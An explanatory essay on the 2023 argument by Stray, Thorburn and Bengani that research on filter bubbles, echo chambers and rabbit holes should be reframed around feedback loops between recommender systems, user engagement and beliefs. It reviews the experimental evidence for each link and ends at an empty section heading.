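# Priyanjana Bengani, Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn on filter bubbles, echo chambers, rabbit holes and feedback loops

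## What did the authors want to put in place of "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "rabbit hole"?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items each user sees from a much larger pool. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all depend on one. For more than a decade critics have accused these systems of closing people off from views they do not share, usually describing the problem as a filter bubble, an echo chamber or a rabbit hole. On 17 April 2023 the website Tech Policy Press published *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, in which Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argued that researchers had defined these metaphors in too many ways for them to guide empirical work. They proposed organising research around feedback loops instead, in which what users engage with changes what they see, what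 they see changes what they think, and what they think changes what they engage with next.

Jonathan Stray was then a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Luke Thorburn a doctoral researcher at King's College London, and Priyanjana Bengani a senior research fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The article continued their series *Understanding Recommenders*, which had covered topics including engagement, amplification and transparency. Thorburn told STAI CDT (2023), his doctoral training centre, that the three wrote for people in policy and civil society who might have no technical background.

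One piece in the series, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describes the machinery behind the argument. A platform first removes forbidden material. A quick, rough selection then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 candidates, and a more careful model scores each one. Most of the score is a weighted sum of predicted engagement, where engagement means what users do with items, such as clicking, watching, liking or sharing:

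score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 4 and a share 8 (these numbers are invented). A post with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.32. A post with chances of 5%, 6% and 3% scores 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.53 and ranks above it, although the user is four times as likely to like the first. Real platforms add other terms, such as a penalty for low-quality news, and often reshuffle the top of the list so that it isn't all about one story. The predictions come from models trained on past engagement, so what a user did last week affects this week's scores, and any feedback loop would start there.

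### Three metaphors and their many meanings

Stray and colleagues trace the worry behind these terms to the 1950s, citing Philip K. Dick's fictional "homeostatic newspaper" and Joseph Klapper's account of mass communication as an "agent of reinforcement". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" in 2001. Eli Pariser, an activist and technology entrepreneur, introduced "filter bubble" in 2011 with the example of two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, distinguish Pariser's bubble, which an algorithm creates around one person, from Sunstein's chamber, which a group's members largely create themselves. "Rabbit hole", from *Alice in Wonderland* or sometimes *The Matrix*, has been a metaphor for independent online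 investigation since at least the mid-1990s. Critics now also use it for recommendations that lead a viewer to increasingly extreme material. Stray and colleagues treat all three as kinds of "information-limiting environment".

Pariser and Sunstein never clearly defined their terms, as the media scholar Axel Bruns complained in *Filter bubble* (2019), so researchers had to supply their own definitions. Pariser described a filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us". Bruns said one exists when the members of a group prefer to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders. Leysen and colleagues (2022) defined it as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations.

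The measures differ as much as the definitions. Kitchens and colleagues (2020) calculated what share of the time a person spent on news sites over four weeks went to sites on the other political side. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) estimated the average political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended to automated accounts, without considering what people read elsewhere.

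Imagine an American liberal who spends a third of her news-reading time on conservative sites but watches left-wing comedy on YouTube, where nearly everything on her homepage leans left. She is well outside a bubble by the first measure and inside one by the second. Whether she is in a bubble also depends on the definition. If her homepage has leaned left to the same degree since she joined, its diversity has not fallen, so she has no bubble in Leysen's sense. If a million other people get much the same homepage, her universe of information is hardly unique. And if she spends her evenings arguing with conservatives in comment threads, she is not in a bubble by Bruns's definition either.

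Real studies diverge in the same way. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted 129 studies, using "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well. They found that 76 supported the hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support. Researchers who looked for clusters of like-minded users in social-media data often found them, while those who asked people about everything they read and watched, including newspapers and television, mostly did not find echo chambers. One team studying Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter found segregated groups in their network of relations but not in their network of retweets. Hartmann and colleagues think the overall balance favours the hypothesis, which seems too generous. If the results depend so heavily on the method, the count of 76 to 26 partly reflects which methods were popular. The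 reviewers also warn that journals prefer positive findings.

### What else was wrong with the studies

Even with agreed definitions, some of this research would still have been flawed. Some of the studies that Stray and colleagues criticise drew on unrepresentative samples, such as a platform's most active users. Researchers who study people posting under #MAGA and #resist will find two hostile camps, because few others use those hashtags, and will learn little about users who came to look at family photos. Findings also become outdated, because platforms change their algorithms so often that a careful audit of a homepage may describe a system that no longer exists by the time a journal publishes it.

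Observational data pose a harder problem. If logs show that a man mostly watches hunting videos and that the recommender mostly suggests them, we can't tell from the logs whether it led him to hunting or responded to an interest he already had. Nor do the logs establish what he likes, though many researchers treat behaviour as if it revealed preference. Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, gives the example of an atheist who visits a religious website to find counterarguments for a debate. A researcher who infers beliefs from visits would wrongly classify him as religious.

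Another mistake is the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups. Regions with heavy internet use may also be regions where people dislike their political opponents, but the heavy users could be students who get on well enough with their opponents, while the dislike comes from their grandparents, who are offline. The same caution applies to reassuring evidence. Bruns cites a finding that polarisation in the United States grew more between 1996 and 2016 among the groups least likely to use the internet. This also compares groups, and Bruns grants that individuals and communities within them may differ a good deal.

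Finally, there is the leap from individuals to society. Dahlgren distinguishes the claim that personalisation gives people different information, which is strong but trivial, from the claim that it polarises society, which is interesting but speculative. A month of one-sided recommendations may narrow what one person reads, but democracy suffers only if she also believes what she reads, hears nothing to the contrary at work or at home, and acts on it, and if many others do the same.

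*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, a May 2026 review by Albert, Leysen and colleagues, analysed 40 empirical studies and found that researchers were using one label for different phenomena. Some looked for the bubble in the recommender's output, for example in the range of topics and political views among the articles that two news sites recommended. Others looked at what users went on to consume, and others at whether users' preferences hardened. One study could therefore find a bubble in the recommendations while another found none in users' preferences, and both could be right. Albert and colleagues chose the 40 papers for variety from a pool of 116, so the review doesn't show how common each approach is.

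### Three variables and three links

Output, consumption and preferences correspond closely to the three variables that Stray and colleagues had asked researchers to measure together: "what is shown", "what is engaged with" and "what is thought". The last covers beliefs, opinions and preferences, and emotions too. Three causal links join the variables into a loop:

1. What users engage with affects what the recommender shows them.
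2. What they see affects what they think. Researchers call this a media effect.
3. What they think affects what they engage with. The tendency to engage more with some content than with other content, especially content that fits one's existing views, goes by the name of selective exposure.

Suppose Rosa is mildly annoyed by her city's plan to close some streets to cars. Her video app offers her twenty clips, two of which attack the plan. She watches both to the end and skips one in which a planner explains it. The recommender's predictions shift, and five of the next twenty clips are attacks. After some weeks, Rosa has gone from thinking the plan clumsy to thinking it corrupt. So she follows two of the campaigners and scrolls past anything from the council, which shifts the predictions again. The loop then repeats, with Rosa more selective about what she watches than she was the first time.

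Any link in this story could fail. The app might limit how many similar clips it puts in a row, the attacks might not affect Rosa, or she might get angrier and still prefer videos about bread. To find out, a researcher would have to measure three variables on the same topic: the attacks Rosa watches, the attacks that appear in her feed, and her opinion of the plan as reported in a survey. A study showing that feeds respond to clicks and another showing that cable news shifts votes do not establish a loop, because they measure different variables. Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence and thought each link probably exists somewhere, though often weakly.

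Bengani, Stray and Thorburn did not claim to have invented the idea of a feedback loop. Pariser had already written of a "you loop", and television producers who chase ratings take part in a slower version. The feedback loop is narrower than the three loose concepts it was meant to replace, and it leaves out some of what people feared under the old names. For example, some extremist organisations recruit with a fixed "curriculum", a kind of rabbit hole that draws the student in without responding to anything the student does.

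Stray and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. First, researchers who describe a feedback loop can replace a vague question with specific ones about what to quantify and which causal relationships to test. Second, they must show a change in what people think. Many earlier researchers had stopped once they found a lopsided feed, to which Stray and colleagues reply, "if the user isn't influenced by what they see, what's the problem?" Third, people can use the idea of a loop to discuss the limits of a recommender's influence, because no loop runs for ever. Rosa, for example, has limited time for video and also talks to her neighbours.

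The authors say the algorithm determines only the first of the three links, which limits what product design can fix. Engineers can change how strongly Rosa's viewing affects her feed, but how she reacts to a clip and what she looks for afterwards depend on her psychology and the society around her. Creators also respond to what people watch. If attacks on the council bring in viewers, campaigners will make more of them, and that will change the pool the recommender draws from.

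This division is a little too neat. Stray and colleagues mention experiments that showed or hid like counts to see whether this changed how selectively people chose. Like counts are part of a platform's design, and they act on the third link. Albert and colleagues make a related complaint that filter-bubble researchers concentrate on the ranking algorithm and seldom give the interface much weight. Platforms probably have some influence over how people choose, though less than they have over the order of the feed.

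### Is the loop the right thing to study?

Bruns would go further than changing the vocabulary. He thinks the filter-bubble idea has drawn scholars away from more important questions. As he reads the evidence, most people already see opposing views online, and committed partisans follow the mainstream press closely to attack it. If there is a filter, he argues, it is in our heads, and researchers should explain why different groups read the same information so differently. He also suggests that the filter-bubble story benefits newspapers and established parties, which can blame algorithms for their losses instead of examining their own failings.

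In a later chapter, also titled *Filter Bubble*, Bruns accepts that users' choices and algorithms might form a feedback loop, but doubts that this happens often, since most people's online networks mix relatives, colleagues and friends with differing views. He warns against just replacing the old metaphor with another simple one, and points to populist politicians, declining civic education and economic inequality as likelier causes of division. In *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment*, Dubois and Renna (2023) also want to abandon both metaphors and direct policy at the underlying causes of online harms.

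The charge of vagueness does not count against the feedback loop, because each of its three links could turn out to be zero. If the second one did, Bruns would have been right about algorithms, and researchers studying the loop would have proved it. His own question, why people take the same report so differently, is about that second link. His point about mixed networks matters most where a feed consists of posts from friends. It matters less for YouTube's homepage or Instagram's Explore page, which, as Thorburn and colleagues explain, regularly include items from sources the user never followed.

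The remaining objection is about priorities, since measuring a minor cause exactly doesn't make it more important. If demagogues and inequality cause most of the damage, long experiments on video apps are an expensive way to find that out. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the apps are a minor cause without running at least a few of these experiments.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different difficulty in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. He reserves "epistemic bubble" for a network that leaves relevant voices out, perhaps by accident. An echo chamber is a community whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside it. New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose the campaigners have told Rosa that the council pays experts to lie about traffic. When an expert then defends the plan, this is just what the campaigners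 predicted, so she trusts them more. Even a perfectly balanced feed will leave her views unchanged or harden them. Nguyen therefore insists that research showing that people meet both sides online is evidence against bubbles but not evidence about echo chambers.

"What is thought" can cover this if researchers treat trust as one of the things people think. A survey could ask Rosa how much she trusts the council as well as what she thinks of its plan. But the second link then needs restating, because Stray and colleagues describe users' beliefs as becoming "more aligned with what they see", whereas Rosa moves away from what the expert tells her. If the same clip moves her trusting neighbour towards the expert's view and Rosa away from it by an equal amount, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who reports only averages will conclude that the clip did nothing. Researchers therefore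 need to measure trust before the exposure as well as after it.

A measure of diversity would also not detect this feedback loop at all. Rosa may comment on the council's clips to jeer at them. The recommender treats her comments as engagement and sends her more from the council, so her feed becomes more balanced week by week while her distrust grows. Stray and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a conservative may arrive at a *New York Times* article through a fellow partisan's dismissive post.

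Nguyen's epistemic bubbles raise another problem. He imagines someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics, and who hears all about opera but nothing about the country's slide into fascism. Nothing this person sees changes their mind, so a survey before and after would show no effect, even though something has plainly gone wrong. The harm appears only when this person is compared with similar people who had fuller information. "A change in what is thought" should therefore mean a difference from what the user would otherwise have thought, which an experiment with a control group can detect.

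Even a good measure of trust doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Nguyen himself notes that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to distrust most people. Carey and Ventham go much further in *There is no fresh air*, arguing that structures fitting his definition are everywhere and that nobody could get by without them. If they are right, a researcher who shows that a recommender lowered Rosa's trust in the council has found an effect, but must still ask whether the council deserved to be trusted.

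## Do clicks change feeds, do feeds change minds, and do minds change clicks?

### From clicks to feeds

Stray and colleagues thought the first link, from clicks to feeds, might be the least interesting of the three, because recommenders are largely meant to show people more of what they engage with. Its strength still needs measuring, because it varies and platforms deliberately break the link for some material, such as terrorist content. Much of the evidence comes from bot audits, in which researchers program automated accounts to watch a particular kind of video and record what the platform recommends next. In the audits of YouTube and TikTok that Stray and colleagues cited, bots that watched partisan videos or unhealthy weight-loss videos tended to get more of them.

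Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 YouTube bots, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories ranging from left to right. They scored videos from −1 to +1 according to whether the Twitter users who shared them followed mostly liberal or mostly conservative figures. The median video on a left-trained bot's homepage scored −0.25, compared with +0.29 for a right-trained bot and −0.04 for a centrist one. The homepages leaned the same way as the videos the bots had watched, but much less strongly. For example, every video a left-trained bot had watched scored below −0.6.

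Each bot then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos, from a starting video equally likely to come from any of the five categories. By the twentieth video, right-trained bots got right-wing videos 1.37 times as often as at the start (a rise from 20% to about 27%), and left-trained bots got left-wing videos 1.32 times as often (a rise from 20% to about 26%). The videos also became slightly more extreme, with the average score moving from −0.80 to −0.86 for left-wing videos and from +0.78 to +0.83 for right-wing ones. Haroon and colleagues call this radicalisation, which is a strong word because the scores moved by only about 0.05 and are based on who shared a video.

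A bot that accepts every suggestion may also exaggerate what happens to people, who turn most suggestions down. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) demonstrated this with a simulation of 600 users and 600 items. Items at the political extremes appealed to only a few users, and the recommender suggested whatever similar users had consumed. When a user started from one far-right item and then picked at random, the far-right share of the recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 rounds. When users picked according to taste, centrists rarely saw such items. Even users who started on the far right consumed no more far-right material than they would have chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender. The model doesn't depend on politics, so a niche like Japanese carpentry could behave the same way. But the simulated users'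 tastes never change, so the model can't represent someone who gradually comes to like what the feed keeps offering.

To separate the algorithm's part from the user's, a researcher needs to know what the same person would watch with and without the recommender's guidance. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with the viewing histories of 125 real users. They included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each user, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then went on to the next 60 videos that the person really watched. The other three let YouTube decide: one always took the top "up next" video, one took random videos from the sidebar, and one took random videos from the homepage.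 The researchers then subtracted:

user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what a rule-following bot watched

Under all three rules, people chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by following YouTube's recommendations, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. After 30 or 40 videos, almost no far-right videos remained in the sidebar, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

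This finding and that of Haroon and colleagues can both be right, because the two teams made different comparisons. Suppose right-wing videos make up 20% of what YouTube recommends to a centrist, 50% of what it recommends to a committed conservative, and 80% of what that conservative picks for himself (these figures are invented). Haroon and colleagues would compare the 50% with the 20% and report a bias towards his side. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare the 50% with the 80% and report a moderating influence.

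The subtraction is less useful for studying feedback loops, though, because it counts everything the person brought to the sixty-first video as preference, including any tastes that YouTube had encouraged in previous years. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They ran the bots in early 2023, so their results don't apply to the algorithm that YouTube used before it made large changes in 2019. Later audits describe a different system again. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports that Mert Can Cakmak and colleagues found that recommendations on YouTube's short-video feed drifted from political clips towards ordinary entertainment.

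### From feeds to minds

Few of the media-effects studies that Stray and colleagues cited involved a recommender system. Non-personalised political advertising seemed to have little effect on how people voted, and watching more Fox News had a modest effect. According to *On or off topic?*, Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns have weak effects because voters have heard so many arguments by election day that a single message hardly matters.

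In 2010 Bond and colleagues tested a get-out-the-vote message on 61 million Facebook users. According to *Social networks and voter turnout*, people who saw the names and pictures of friends who had voted were 2.08% more likely to report voting than people who saw only practical information. In public voting records the difference was only 0.39%, so it is risky to rely on what people report. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates that the message added about 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 through their friends. An effect too small to notice in one person may still matter in an election. But Facebook had pinned the message to the top of the feed, so the experiment is weak evidence about ranking.

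In Facebook's emotion experiment, researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in users' feeds, and the emotions expressed in those users' own posts changed. This was weak evidence about what users felt, because people who see gloomy posts from their friends may hold back a cheerful one without feeling any worse. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes the public outcry that followed the experiment.

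Meta's researchers and outside academics tested much larger changes during the 2020 US presidential election, this time on users who had agreed to take part. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 people. For about half of them, Facebook spent three months demoting everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other). They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another).

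Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Neither affective polarisation nor issue polarisation changed significantly over three months.

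Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some participants got two recommendations from each side of the issue. Others got three from the same side as the last video and one from the opposite side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants' opinions, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), mostly did not change, although Liu and colleagues could reliably have detected shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moved moderates who had started with a conservative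 video 0.05 to the right.

But the slanted recommendations barely changed what people watched. They raised the share of own-side videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is a quarter or a half of one video about the minimum wage, which probably wouldn't change many people's politics. The fourth experiment avoids this problem by giving participants a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Rising extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the researchers could detect persuasion when it happened.

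In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did change how people felt. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group.

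Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be between almost nothing and about four degrees. The researchers asked only about feelings towards the other party, which are half of affective polarisation as most people define it. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

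Piccardi and colleagues probably found an effect where Nyhan and colleagues did not because the two experiments removed different things. Nyhan and colleagues pushed down like-minded sources whatever they posted, which was mostly not political. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. If the participants' feeds were similar, someone who saw 267 posts a day saw about 18 political ones, perhaps ten of them from like-minded sources, and lost three or four of those. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, politics and social issues filled about a third of the feed, and the group with reduced exposure saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group. A post calling Republicans traitors may affect a Democrat's opinion of Republicans more than a fellow Democrat's holiday photos, which probably have little effect.

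The results may also differ less than they appear to. Assuming that ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a shift of two degrees is 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could not confidently rule out an effect of that size on every measure, but most of their estimates were within 0.03 of zero, so this can't be the whole explanation. In the chronological-feed experiment, users saw more politics but, on Facebook, less incivility, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Switching off an algorithm also may not undo the effects it has already had. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* raises this possibility about a 2023 experiment in which the effects lasted after users left the algorithmic feed.

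The evidence that feeds change minds is therefore stronger for hostile content than for one-sided content. This matters for the feedback loop because a recommender that learns from clicks might supply much more of one than the other. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

### From minds to clicks

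People prefer material that agrees with them, but usually not by much. Stray and colleagues quote a 2018 review by Andrew Guess and others, who concluded that people seek out information they agree with more than they avoid information they disagree with, and that social cues can override both tendencies. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random.

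Part of the reason may be that they couldn't tell which videos matched their politics. In a separate test, people guessed a video's politics from the recommendation page more accurately than chance, but they did badly with some types of video, especially liberal ones about gun control. The same people might therefore show stronger selective exposure in a feed that clearly labels its sources.

Strong partisans often read news from the other side. Dahlgren reports one study in which people who used white supremacist websites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to visit the *New York Times* site in a given month. He also cites pooled studies in which people who were more confident of their views encountered more information that challenged those views. These findings count against the simple idea that conviction leads to isolation, though visits are a crude measure. White supremacists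 may read more news of every kind, and Stray and colleagues mention evidence that committed conservatives choose the *New York Times* articles that suit them best.

All of this evidence is correlational. To show that beliefs cause clicks, a researcher would have to change what people believe and then see whether they click differently, which is difficult and often unethical. Comparing people's stated opinions with their choices isn't enough. Rosa may skip the council's clips about the street closures because she distrusts the council, or because the clips are dull. Her job as a delivery driver might explain both her opinion and her viewing. Many experimenters therefore change something easier, such as whether like counts are visible. Those experiments show what can alter selective exposure, but not whether beliefs cause it.

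Changing people's beliefs by changing their feed creates another difficulty, because it also changes what they can click on. Nyhan and colleagues found that users who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources became more likely to engage with the ones that remained and less likely to engage with each post from the other side, although their measured attitudes had not changed. The scarcity of like-minded posts could explain this as easily as a change in belief could. Researchers would have to return everyone to the same feed afterwards and compare what they clicked on to isolate the effect of belief.

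### Large effects in a few people, or slow effects in many

People's opinions must come from somewhere, so even if single items hardly change them on average, those averages may miss larger effects. Stray and colleagues suggested that recommenders might have large effects on a few individuals, or that effects might build up over years of repeated themes.

If one person in a hundred became 10 degrees colder towards the other party and nobody else changed, the average shift would be 0.1 degrees. That is about a twentieth of what Piccardi and colleagues measured and too small for any of these experiments to detect. But one in a hundred of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020 is 2.3 million people.

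Researchers can find such people only if they know which groups to examine. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* mentions a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on the public but affected particular groups differently. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 subgroup estimates, dividing people by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy and previous exposure, and found nothing significant. They would probably have noticed a large effect among the most ideologically extreme users, for example, but would have missed one among people who had something else in common, such as a recent divorce. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and also found none. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately sampled the rare heavy viewers whom surveys tend to miss, but they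 used bots, so they could not measure changes in opinion.

None of these experiments could have detected effects that build up over years. The Meta experiments lasted three months, Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds for a week, and Liu and colleagues' participants watched videos for 23 minutes. Nyhan and colleagues found that their results did not differ by how long people had been on Facebook. This is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because removing content for three months may not reverse the effect of seeing it for a decade.

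How much an effect builds up depends on how quickly it fades. If each week of hostile posts cools someone's feelings by 2 degrees, and half of the accumulated change disappears every week, the total levels off at 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4 degrees. If only a tenth disappears each week, it levels off at 20. Piccardi and colleagues could not estimate this rate because they took their last measurements the day after the experiment. They compare their result with about three years' change in American partisan hostility, but the two are not equivalent, because the experimental effect might disappear within two weeks.

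Polarisation is widespread, so effects that accumulate slowly seem a better explanation for it. Large effects in a few people would better fit violent radicalisation, which is rare.

### Polarisation, radicalisation and mental health

The evidence is thinnest on radicalisation. Haroon and colleagues measured the slant of videos, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how far people's viewing departed from the recommendations, but neither team measured anyone's beliefs. Liu and colleagues did, but they avoided white nationalism, pro-ISIS videos and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. Somebody who goes from supporting a small rise in the minimum wage to a large one has taken a more extreme position without becoming an extremist. None of these researchers tested whether recommendations make people more sympathetic to political violence, and an experiment that added violent propaganda to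 people's feeds would be hard to justify.

Mental health needs separate evidence too. The weight-loss audits used bots, so they test only whether clicks change feeds and can't show whether those feeds contribute to eating disorders. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. People who saw more reported increases of about the same size. The researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment, and a passing mood is very different from depression. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools trials in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts, and reports an average gain in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. People who leave Facebook also lose messages from friends, group chats and a way to pass the time, so these trials can't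 show how much of the gain, if any, came from escaping the recommender.

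## Has anyone shown a complete feedback loop?

Showing that all three links exist would not show that the loop matters, because the strengths of the links multiply. Suppose Rosa's neighbours add her to a group chat, and their posts lead her to watch ten extra clips a week attacking the street closures. For each extra attack she watches, the recommender puts 0.8 more attacks in her feed. Each extra attack in her feed moves her opinion by 0.1 points, and each point makes her watch 0.5 more attacks. (This is only an illustration. Neither the numbers nor the calculation comes from Stray and colleagues.) After one trip round the loop, the ten clips have produced this many more:

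10 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

Those produce another 0.016, and so on. For as long as the neighbours keep posting, Rosa's extra viewing settles at

10 × (1 + 0.04 + 0.04² + …) = 10 × 1/(1 − 0.04) ≈ 10.4 clips a week

That is about 1.04 times the original push. Although all three links are real, the loop has added less than half a clip. If the strengths were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, each trip around the loop would return 0.72 of the push, and the total would settle at 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 times the push. Rosa would watch nearly 36 extra clips. If the product reached 1, the sum would have no limit, and her viewing would grow until she ran out of clips or time.

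In this calculation, how much redesigning a recommender would help depends on the two human links, which the engineers don't control. If they halve the recommender's response to clicks from 0.8 to 0.4, the weak loop drops from 10.4 clips to 10.2, which nobody would notice, while the strong one drops from 36 to 16.

Multiplying the links makes sense only if researchers measure the same variables throughout, which is why Stray and colleagues insisted on consistent measures.

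### Where loops settle

Stray and colleagues expected any loop to reach a saturation point, and asked how far people would change before then and whether it would take one trip around the loop or several. One trip produces nearly all the change in the weak example, while the strong example needs six trips to produce 90% of it. If each trip took a month, a three-month experiment would end with Rosa at 26 extra clips, well short of the eventual 36.

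Real links also change strength as the loop runs. Damian Trilling, a communication researcher whose group the 2023 article praised for thinking clearly about feedback loops, makes this argument in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* (2024). The first article someone reads on a subject may affect them a good deal and the fiftieth hardly at all. A reader who gets bored with sport also clicks on something else, and the recommender then offers less sport. Trilling concludes that loops between people and algorithms tend towards an equilibrium. He accepts that some loops run out of control, and mentions the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which other researchers have linked to social media, but he doesn't think such cases are typical.

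This is a good argument against the idea that every loop ends in extremism, but an equilibrium can still be harmful, and Rosa's 36 clips are also an equilibrium. Boredom only turns people away from content they tire of, so it may protect sports fans more than it protects someone who enjoys being angry at the council.

### What was missing in 2023

The closest work Stray and colleagues could find was research on "reinforcing spirals", in which what people read and watch strengthens their beliefs, and their beliefs in turn guide what they read and watch. Most of these researchers studied television, radio, newspapers or particular news sites, so they had no reason to examine how clicks change a feed. They also tended to use crude measures, such as how many days a week someone used a source, which can't distinguish a conservative who reads the *New York Times* for its crossword from one who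 reads its editorials.

Researchers at DeepMind had modelled the whole loop, but only in simulation. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who chose from five recommendations at a time, drawn from a pool of 100 items. For about half the items, each click made the user a little more interested and each refusal a little less. With four of the five recommenders they tried, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. The fifth picked items at random, and even then the user's interests slowly drifted. A constant supply of new items, combined with regular experiments on what the user might like, could stop the drift.

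The simplest version of their model shows how much depends on the assumption about people:

interest next time = (1 + k) × interest now + b

Let b be 1 and let interest start at 0. If k is −0.5, interest rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and levels off at 2. If k is +0.5, it rises to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keeps growing. Trilling in effect argues that k turns negative once people have had enough. A simulation can't settle this, because the programmer chooses k. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't observe interests directly and would need a good proxy for them.

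### The experiment the authors wanted

Stray and colleagues outlined a test with real people, using the example of a video platform suspected of pushing users towards violent extremism. The researchers would first build a classifier to score how extreme each video is. They would measure "what is shown" as the average score of a person's recommendations. They would measure "what is engaged with" as the probability that the person watches at least two minutes of a video, given that the platform offered it and given its score and position in the feed. They would measure "what is thought" with a survey such as the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale.

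Three experiments would follow, one for each link:

1. A browser extension plays extreme videos in the background, so that the platform records more interest in them than the user really has. The researchers see how the recommendations change.
2. The researchers make people's feeds more or less extreme and survey their sympathy for violence before and after.
3. They keep watching what the same people choose, to see whether those whose sympathy has fallen also pick less extreme videos.

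The experiments might run for six months, with enough participants to detect effects that build up slowly or occur only in certain groups. Because adding violent propaganda to people's feeds could do harm, the authors suggested that the second experiment should perhaps only make feeds less extreme. They said one such study might establish only one kind of loop in one setting, and they didn't offer the plan as a gold standard.

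The ethical limit should also apply to the first experiment. If the hidden viewing works, the platform will recommend more extreme videos to a real person, which is what the limit was meant to prevent. The extension would have to record and hide those recommendations, or play unusually mild videos instead.

An experiment that makes feeds milder also tests only whether people become less extreme. Removing content may not undo its effects, so this safe version could find little change even on a platform that has radicalised many of its users.

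### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

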